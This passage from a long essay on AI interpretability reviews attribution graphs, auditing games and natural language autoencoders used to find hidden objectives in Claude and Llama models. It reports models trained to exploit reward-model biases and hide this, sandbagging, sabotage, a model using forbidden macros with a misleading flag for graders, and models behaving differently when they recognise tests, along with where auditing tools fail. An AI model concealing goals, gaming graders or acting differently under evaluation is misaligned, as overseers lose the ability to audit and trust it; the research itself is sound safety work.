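The steps a model writes out can mislead in the same way. When Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched internal features for the square root of 64. But when the researchers asked for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and gave a wrong answer as a hint, Haiku worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. Earlier researchers had found such false reasoning by changing the prompt and seeing how the answer changed, but here it was visible in the graph of a single response.

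### Planning a rhyme

Haiku also completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. They expected it to improvise the line and choose a rhyme at the end.

The graph contradicted them, because features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. These features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The second line compares the man's hunger to that of a starving rabbit, and the "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which introduces the comparison.

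When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme. They then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, the same change had an effect only at the line break, which is good evidence that the plan was located there. Anthropic later repeated the rhyme test on Claude Opus 4.6, using a tool that translates activations into sentences.

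Nobody had planted this behaviour, and the researchers expected the opposite, so finding it is fairly good evidence that the method can work when the answer isn't known in advance. The result is weaker on coverage, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. That uncertainty would matter far more to someone looking for a plan to deceive people.

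### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes, but working out the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, and testing it can take longer.

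Each graph explains a single output token, and Anthropic had not extended the method to prompts longer than about 100 tokens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists reasoning spread over sentences or paragraphs as a case where the method fails, because it is often unclear which token to trace. At an hour per graph, tracing every token in a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would take one person about five years of full-time work. Errors also build up when the model takes many internal steps.

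Another limitation is that the graph takes attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved but not why. When asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answered B. The graph showed that this was because of a feature active on option B, but not how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, which was the interesting part. The method even fails to explain the simple pattern-copying that researchers had already traced to pairs of attention heads.

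The transcoder fails to capture what the model computes on some prompts. When the researchers scrambled the letters in a request for malicious software, Haiku refused, but nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also leave out inactive features, which makes it hard to explain why a model failed to do something. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. The researchers found this only by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person called Michael Batkin.

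Lindsey and colleagues rightly think that the method might catch a safety problem by luck but would very likely miss important ones. Finding nothing should therefore only slightly reduce suspicion of a model.

#### Later improvements

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the most obvious gap in the original method. It explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to the graphs. This also gives researchers much more to read, because attention depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions. Haiku's transcoder has an average of 235 active features per token, so two positions alone give about 55,000 possible pairs.

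Anthropic also made the work easier for others to check. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces graphs for several open-weight models. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Others have tried to reduce the manual work. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* proposes a way to automatically group and label a graph's features. Its evidence comes from short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and the paper does not claim that the method works on long reasoning.

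These projects improve the explanation of a single step and make it easier to obtain, but following a long argument from one token to the next is still difficult. Barez and colleagues warned in 2026 that models may develop reasoning faster than researchers learn to trace it.

### Whether Haiku's addition is alien

Lindsey and colleagues describe AI as a new kind of intelligence that resembles ours in some ways and is "entirely alien in others". The way Haiku adds might seem alien. It estimates the size of a sum and finds the last digit in parallel. Nobody taught it to do this, and the written explanations it learned from describe another method. Researchers who trusted those explanations, or Haiku's own, would have misunderstood how it adds.

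But the method is best described as a familiar calculation rearranged. People estimate sums, memorise the addition table for single digits, and use the last digit to check an answer. A person could learn Haiku's method in a few minutes and use it on paper. It is much closer to the image model that relies on the fisherman's fingers than to Benson-Tilsen's hash table.

This still counts against Yudkowsky's claim that GPT-3's thinking would remain unintelligible, since researchers understood part of a later commercial model's thinking well enough to change its answers in mostly predictable ways. They did so without knowing in advance what method the model used. People can therefore understand a process that is new to them, provided it uses concepts they have.

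Labelling features was harder than the finished account suggests. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several when they looked only at ordinary text. They thought the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it. They corrected the mistake by plotting the feature's activity over every possible sum. Nobody can check every possible input for a feature related to refusing requests or deceiving users, so similar mistakes there could easily go unnoticed.

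The successful cases also can't show how common alien concepts are. Researchers are satisfied with a graph when they can label its features, so a computation built on concepts they lack would probably end up among the failures. It might appear as features nobody could name or disappear into the error terms. The failures aren't evidence of alien concepts either, because most of them may have ordinary causes, such as the method not explaining attention.

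## Finding an objective that researchers had hidden in a model

Interventions can test parts of an attribution graph, but nobody has a complete record of what Haiku computes, so nobody can measure how much the method misses. The auditing game avoids this problem by having researchers create the thing to be found. One researcher alters a network, and another has to work out what changed. Olah's team at OpenAI was already using the game in 2019 to measure its progress. In Hubinger's example in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the first researcher makes an image network label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. The second receives only the altered network and may use only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the network mislabels.

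That last rule is important because anyone who could look at the mistakes might notice the rifles straight away, and the game would no longer test the tools. Later versions have mostly dropped the rule because their organisers want to know whether auditors can find a problem by any means. This makes it harder to tell how much interpretability contributed when the auditors win.

### A model that learned to please its graders

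In March 2025, Anthropic reported a much more ambitious game using a version of Claude. The hidden objective concerned reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training as a substitute for human judgement. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes whether or not it suits the dish. They trained Claude to exploit these biases for high scores, even when people would prefer a different answer, and to hide this when asked. Hubinger, by then a researcher at Anthropic, said the work took months and required several new techniques.

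Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training in more detail, because they repeated it on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. It had three stages:

1. The model read invented documents describing the 52 biases.
2. It learned to act on them. Anthropic had used example answers followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for what it does. The replication used pairs of answers and trained the model to prefer the one that exploited more biases.
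3. An automated interrogator tried to extract confessions, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that gave nothing away.

In the replication, the second stage left out five of the biases, but the model began to exploit those more often too. It had therefore learned something more general than a list of habits, close to "do whatever reward models score highly". One of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a chatbot's behaviour, so keeping the objective secret was one way of pursuing it.

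### Which evidence gave it away

Four teams investigated Anthropic's model without knowing what the objective was. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so comparing the teams can't show how much of their success came from interpretability. The weights let auditors use sparse autoencoders, which revealed features related to the model's objective that were active even in response to innocent questions. Auditors could also search the training data for clues, and if their sample included the documents about the 52 biases, a good search could have found the objective in plain English.

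A third kind of evidence came from the model's behaviour. The model had learned to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant, so researchers had it write the user's next message instead. "Sometimes its simulated user will just totally spill the beans," Marks told VentureBeat. The simulated user revealed the objective in 1.2 per cent of samples. When the model was asked to continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, the rate rose to 11.4 per cent. Even at 1.2 per cent, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one of 100 samples will reveal the objective, though someone still has to notice it.

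When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried both tricks on their Llama version, the tricks revealed almost nothing after the third stage of training. They then used a sparse autoencoder and examined the 20 features with the highest total activity across their prompts. One was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. These habits have little in common except the planted objective, and the same feature was active on the documents from the first stage. This is fairly good evidence that the model had linked them.

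It is weaker evidence that an auditor would have made the connection. The researchers already knew the answer, and in the ordinary Llama the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the answer. The sparse autoencoder in the original audit had an advantage because Anthropic had also trained it on the planted documents.

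Four human teams are also too few to measure how well a method works, and nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play it and described them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The investigator agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. In one successful run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water.

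Overall, the agent won only 13 per cent of the time, partly because it tended to fix on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42 per cent. If runs were independent, a set of just four would include a correct answer 43 per cent of the time, so the pooled system probably had trouble recognising the right answer when one of its runs had found it. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may overstate the agent's ability. Researchers have since audited the same model with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences.

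### Success rates by tool

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models instead of one. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. The gentler method for this showed the models examples of concealment, and the harsher one also penalised confessions. Before the training against confessing, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9 per cent. After the harsher method, the rates were about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

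The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with its target, and the researchers added one other tool at a time. At the end it made ten guesses, and it won if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
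| Dictating the start of the reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model. They needed the helper, which produced many varied prompts and returned all the answers, because the agent used the same techniques poorly on its own. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have asked the model to continue raw text, it never did.

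The five tools for examining a model's internals helped mainly with easy targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents with the gentler concealment training, but on models with the harsher training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. The hardest targets were models trained on conversations and then given the harsher training. Success on those averaged 22.2 per cent across all tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

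Sparse autoencoders did have one notable success. In one group of models, the agent discovered the opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 with the autoencoders, because features related to AI governance and regulation pointed it in the right direction. Two of the tools with a helper did better still, succeeding in 15. With the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. Having the model write user messages worked very well, because the invented users repeatedly said they were from Anthropic.

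The agent's mistakes partly explain why interpretability did worse. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent missed this excellent clue and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have interpreted it correctly. However, the agent also misread behavioural evidence, so its weakness doesn't fully explain the result. The result agrees with Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test, where sparse autoencoders also found relevant information but performed worse than a simpler method.

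#### Games with innocent models

Every model in AuditBench had something hidden in it, and the agent had ten guesses, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would wrongly report finding something in a model with nothing hidden. Two other auditing games included models with nothing hidden.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to judge the models, and he classified all five correctly without examining their internals. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging obscured the transcripts that revealed sabotage. The case was easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they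 were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

The UK AI Security Institute's auditors did much worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether they could recognise models that sandbag, meaning that they perform below their real ability on certain tests. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of five models correctly. They had wrongly identified all three normal models as sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, still slightly worse than tossing a coin. Linear probes were considerably more informative than behavioural methods, but they gave false positives, and the auditors had trouble knowing when to trust them.

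Taylor and colleagues also found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the underperforming models' full performance. A developer could therefore remove this kind of underperformance without detecting it or understanding how it worked. The training was not a reliable way to detect underperformance, because it sometimes improved normal models too.

### Whether planted objectives are too easy to find

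The main objection to all these games is that researchers put the objective there, usually by training an existing model on a large amount of material about one subject. Such training may leave much clearer marks than ordinary training would. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, October 2025) showed that it often does.

They studied 33 models of a kind that safety researchers often build for experiments. They had trained 20 themselves, using invented documents to teach false facts. Other researchers had trained the remaining 13 for earlier experiments: six on bad advice about subjects such as medicine or investing, six to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one on lists of numbers, which gave it a preference for cats. The underlying models had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

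Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original version on the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts. For each position *j*, they subtracted one activation from the other in the middle layer and averaged the result:

δⱼ = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

Averaging removes whatever depends on the particular text. If the differences for three texts were (1.1, 0.4), (0.9, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.1), the average would be (1.0, 0). The average keeps a constant shift in one direction, which the new training has added even to texts unrelated to that training.

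The researchers interpreted this direction by finding the words it made the model more likely to produce, and by adding it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When they asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it talked about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks. For the cat-loving model, the words the direction made more likely included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the training data had contained only numbers.

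They then gave these clues to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each model had been trained on. The agent identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models when it could ask them up to five questions, and for 82 per cent when it could ask none. An agent without the clues identified it for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The agent with the clues also got the specific details largely right for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without them.

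Minder and colleagues treat these figures mainly as a warning about the test models, though the figures alone would be among the best evidence that interpretability outperforms behavioural testing. When the researchers applied the method to broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, they found little or no trace of it. Narrow training was still visible when they compared the final model with a version from before its chatbot training, so the planted subject had obscured the traces of a much broader change.

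They think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by representing cakes in its activations all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the activation along δ with its value from the original model. The models got worse at predicting the cake documents and others like them, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

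This explanation also suggests mixing in unrelated text as a remedy. Adding one ordinary document for every ten planted ones weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of ordinary and planted documents, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, roughly the score for naming only the subject. But the models also absorbed the false facts less well, and one small Llama model lost much of what the researchers wanted it to learn. Minder and colleagues therefore advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the objective. They also suggest choosing examples that don't all share one concept.

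AuditBench's results are consistent with this. Half of the conversations used to plant its behaviours were ordinary, and the models that learned from conversations were harder to audit than those that learned from documents. The two groups differed in other ways, so mixing in ordinary conversations may not be the reason. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends a more thorough change in which test models are created by a process that could plausibly produce the real problem. Its example is a model that becomes misaligned after learning to cheat for rewards. Similar training should produce roughly similar representations.

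Minder and colleagues did not test Anthropic's 2025 model. It had gone through several kinds of training, so its objective may have been less obvious than the cake examples they studied. Planting a goal can also make it harder to find, because researchers can train the model not to confess it, and a model that picks up a bad goal by accident usually won't have had that training. The objection rules out assuming that success rates on planted goals carry over to natural ones, but it doesn't show that natural goals are always harder to find.

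### What a successful audit supports

A success is most convincing when the auditors find something and then confirm it. An agent that suspects a model promotes bottled water can ask it for travel advice and check whether bottled water comes up. That confirmation would be just as good if nobody had planted the habit. The 2025 audit therefore supports the modest claim that people with access to the weights and training data can discover an objective nobody has told them about. Interpretability provided useful leads, though the later benchmarks give little reason to think it was the best way to get them.

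An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Marks told VentureBeat that if the best auditors fail to find a hidden goal, "that will provide some assurance". How much assurance depends on how often auditors find the hidden goals that exist. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden goal and that auditors never report one in a model that has none. If they catch 90 per cent of hidden goals, only about 1 per cent of the models that pass have one. If they catch 22 per cent, as on AuditBench's hardest targets, the figure is 8 per cent, barely below the 10 per cent before the audit. Nobody knows how often auditors catch goals that arise by themselves, which is the rate a developer would need.

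Auditors have found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's agents helped to examine Claude Opus 4 before its release and found that two copies of it very often began to express spiritual bliss if they talked for long enough. But an agent noticed this by holding conversations, so it is not an example of using interpretability to find an objective that nobody planted.

The games also do little to address Yudkowsky's worry about concealment. The models in Anthropic's game and in AuditBench learned not to reveal their objectives in what they wrote, but nobody trained them to hide anything from a sparse autoencoder, which is the case where he expects the tools to fail. The objectives were also familiar. Anthropic's researchers had written an English description of their game's objective before Claude learned it, so an auditor who found the right feature already had words for what it meant.

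## Translating a model's activations into sentences

Auditors who find a revealing feature still have to work out what it means, and the agents in the auditing games sometimes failed to. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that skips this step by translating activations directly into English. The method, called a natural language autoencoder, uses two language models. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the same information. The description can still be false, and most of the dispute about the method is over how often that happens.

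### Earlier attempts

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 read the texts that activated a neuron most and proposed what they had in common. OpenAI scored the label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a label can score well because it describes something that tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to. Such a label may predict the neuron's activity poorly when the texts change.

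Activation oracles, introduced in 2025, are language models that take activations as input and answer questions about them. Anthropic trained them to answer questions with known answers, such as whether a text was positive in tone, and to guess the words before or after an activation. In one test, it gave an oracle activations from a model trained to hint at a word without stating it, and asked, "What is the secret word?" The oracles were the best method, or tied for best, on three of four auditing tasks of this sort. Anthropic warned that an oracle might report its own inferences as the model's. For example, if the activations encoded several clues that a user was Irish but not that conclusion, the oracle might infer it and attribute it to the model.

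Researchers who tried the oracles on other safety tasks in 2026 found them hard to use. In one set of tests, about half the answers were too vague to be informative. In another, they took the same phrases from two kinds of run, one where the model had all the facts needed to solve a problem and one where it lacked some. The oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 cases, so it was probably relying more on the nearby words than on the model's state. Oracles also answer only the questions people think to ask.

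### How the two models learn

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser receives one activation in the place where a word would normally enter the model, and it writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor reads only those snippets and outputs an activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

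loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) is what the reconstructor makes of the description. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

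If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the descriptions reduced it to 0.15, the fraction would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because it picks words one at a time and there are no correct descriptions to train it on. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and learns to favour those from which the reconstructor most accurately reconstructs the activation.

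The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be in English, or even to make sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list the features a language model would be representing at the end of each snippet. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. In the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style it had learned. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text even while reconstruction improved.

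The two models don't seem to have hidden a private code inside normal-looking sentences, though they could have. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions from one released autoencoder and also found little loss in reconstruction quality.

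The method takes a lot of compute because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers therefore have to choose which activations to verbalise, and they can easily miss a thought that appears only briefly.

### Findings from the Claude audits

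Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model began writing in it. In one conversation, they referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. It seemed so strongly disposed to treat the user as Russian that the researchers suspected its training data. They searched for and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

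This is probably the method's best result. Nobody had planted the fault, the descriptions suggested where it came from, and the researchers confirmed this in files that anyone could read. Developers might have found the data without the descriptions, since answers in the wrong language are an obvious reason to check the training data for mismatched languages. But the descriptions suggested a more specific fault than the behaviour alone did.

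The researchers also checked the descriptions against an attribution graph in a case where Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's output. A user asked it to run code for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The attribution graph supported this, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 active while the model was still reading the question. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, and they found no sign that it had planned to deceive anyone.

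#### Editing a description to change behaviour

Researchers can also use descriptions to intervene on a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the man who grabs a carrot, this time with Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions of the description into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation at that point. The model then compared the man's hunger to that of "a ferocious mouse".

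The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may rebuild it imperfectly. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so even when the edit worked, it might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned.

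A second experiment, on a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, avoids this problem. Anthropic had told the model to complete a task without macros, which are small automated programs. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script, where it had no function. The verbaliser described this as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task, though the model had written nothing about a grader. Anthropic did not test whether these hidden thoughts about grading affected what the model did.

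To study such thoughts in a simpler setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were "penalised" instead of "rewarded", and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. The edit did not insert the word "odd" or any particular number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward.

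Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but think it could be a belief, a copy of the instructions, or just a tendency towards some answers, since the edit would affect all three in the same way. The result is also fragile, because small changes to the prompt alter how often the model picks even numbers, and the effect does not seem to occur at all through Claude's public interface.

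### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Developers usually detect this by reading the model's written reasoning. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI also reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

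Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a search for internal signs that a model recognises tests, made before natural language autoencoders existed. Anthropic compared a version from early in Sonnet 4.5's post-training with the finished model. In scenarios designed to elicit bad behaviour, features for fake or suspicious content were among those that had grown most. Suppressing features and directions of this kind could make the model misbehave more, mainly by going along with harmful requests. Even in the worst case, it behaved no worse than Anthropic's previous models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles.

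For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's transcripts and used the verbaliser to describe the activations at each one. They counted the model as aware of being tested in a transcript if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. On a sample of 186 descriptions, the grading model's judgements matched those of two of the researchers 97 per cent of the time. The audit of Mythos Preview instead used the point just before each of the model's replies, so its rates are per reply and not directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6.

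| Model | Material | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own coding sessions (control) | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Opus 4.6 | Real conversations on claude.ai (control) | Under 1% |
| Mythos Preview | Automated safety audits | 7.6%, plus 9.4% ambiguous |
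| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own coding sessions (control) | About 0.3% (7 of about 2,700) |

The two coding sessions flagged for Opus 4.6 were conversations about designing tests, so flagging them was an understandable mistake. Of 16 evaluations, 10 had rates above 5 per cent, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in writing.

The researchers checked the measurement in three ways, one of which was comparing tests with real use. They also added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, which raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, while subtracting it lowered the rate. Finally, they had Claude make the test prompts more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just run the measurement in the lab. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven rewritten evaluations,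 though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that none of these checks shows that the model believes it is being tested, because a representation of artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way to all three. They are right about the wording of the claim, but developers face much the same problem whatever the model believes. If it behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial, its test results will be too optimistic. The difference matters more for judging whether the model is deliberately changing its behavior for its testers.

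The percentages mean little on their own because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If mentions of a test occurred independently in just 0.6 per cent of descriptions, the method would flag 26 per cent of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only for comparisons. The method can also miss awareness that the model expresses in writing. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about being tested more often than the verbaliser detected it. The 50 sampled tokens usually came from other parts of a long response, and even descriptions of tokens right next to the written remark did not mention it.

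Anthropic had also built a probe for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. It was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, which makes it harder to use one method to confirm the other, though both clearly flagged some transcripts. In one of them, the model ran a shop on a fictional black market and refused to arrange a purchase of enriched uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser described the exchange as a safety evaluation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, also showed significant rates of test awareness and reasoning about grading, some of it unwritten.

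### A second attempt at the planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on the version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this. They asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the common cause of the model's odd habits. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the verbaliser succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

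In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these identified the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. This time, neither the sparse autoencoder nor the verbaliser had trained on the invented documents about the 52 biases.

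However, the verbaliser started out as a copy of the planted model, which had been trained on the documents, so the descriptions may have come partly from what the verbaliser had already learned. This matters for the claim that the method reads thoughts, but hardly for an audit, because an auditor can learn the secret just as well from a copy. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work on the same model had found the objective. Descriptions from verbalisers trained on a later layer included individual biases but not reward models, and auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use.

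Searching the training data still worked better than the verbaliser when the auditors had the right data. Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training often typed in "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, and the verbaliser added nothing. When it did help, it mainly helped agents connect habits they had already found, and it did not help them find many more.

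Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a variant of the method on models trained to conceal a secret word. The verbaliser described how each model's activations differed from those of the original model it was made from. This recovered the word for most of the models. Planted secrets like these may be easier to find than anything that arises by accident.

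### False claims in the descriptions

The description that mentioned the rabbit also attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" to the preceding text, which contained nothing like it. Researchers call such inventions confabulations. To measure them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbaliser on ordinary documents and had a smaller Claude model compare its claims with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For example, the verbaliser might correctly describe a passage as being about Korean historical records but name a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

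The rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly constant throughout training. The researchers had reason to hope it would fall, because deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found worse results in smaller models. They examined the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the model, the source text failed to support, or contradicted, between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the explanations. When they repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A language model judged the claims. The figures may also overstate the problem, because a correct claim about what the model expects next could count as unsupported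 by the text so far.

The same descriptions were useful. Given only a description, another model could pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. An example from Lek and colleagues shows how a description can be both useful and false. The source text gave Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the man's real name. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they still indicate that the text is correcting somebody's name, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs.

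#### Why reconstruction doesn't guarantee truth

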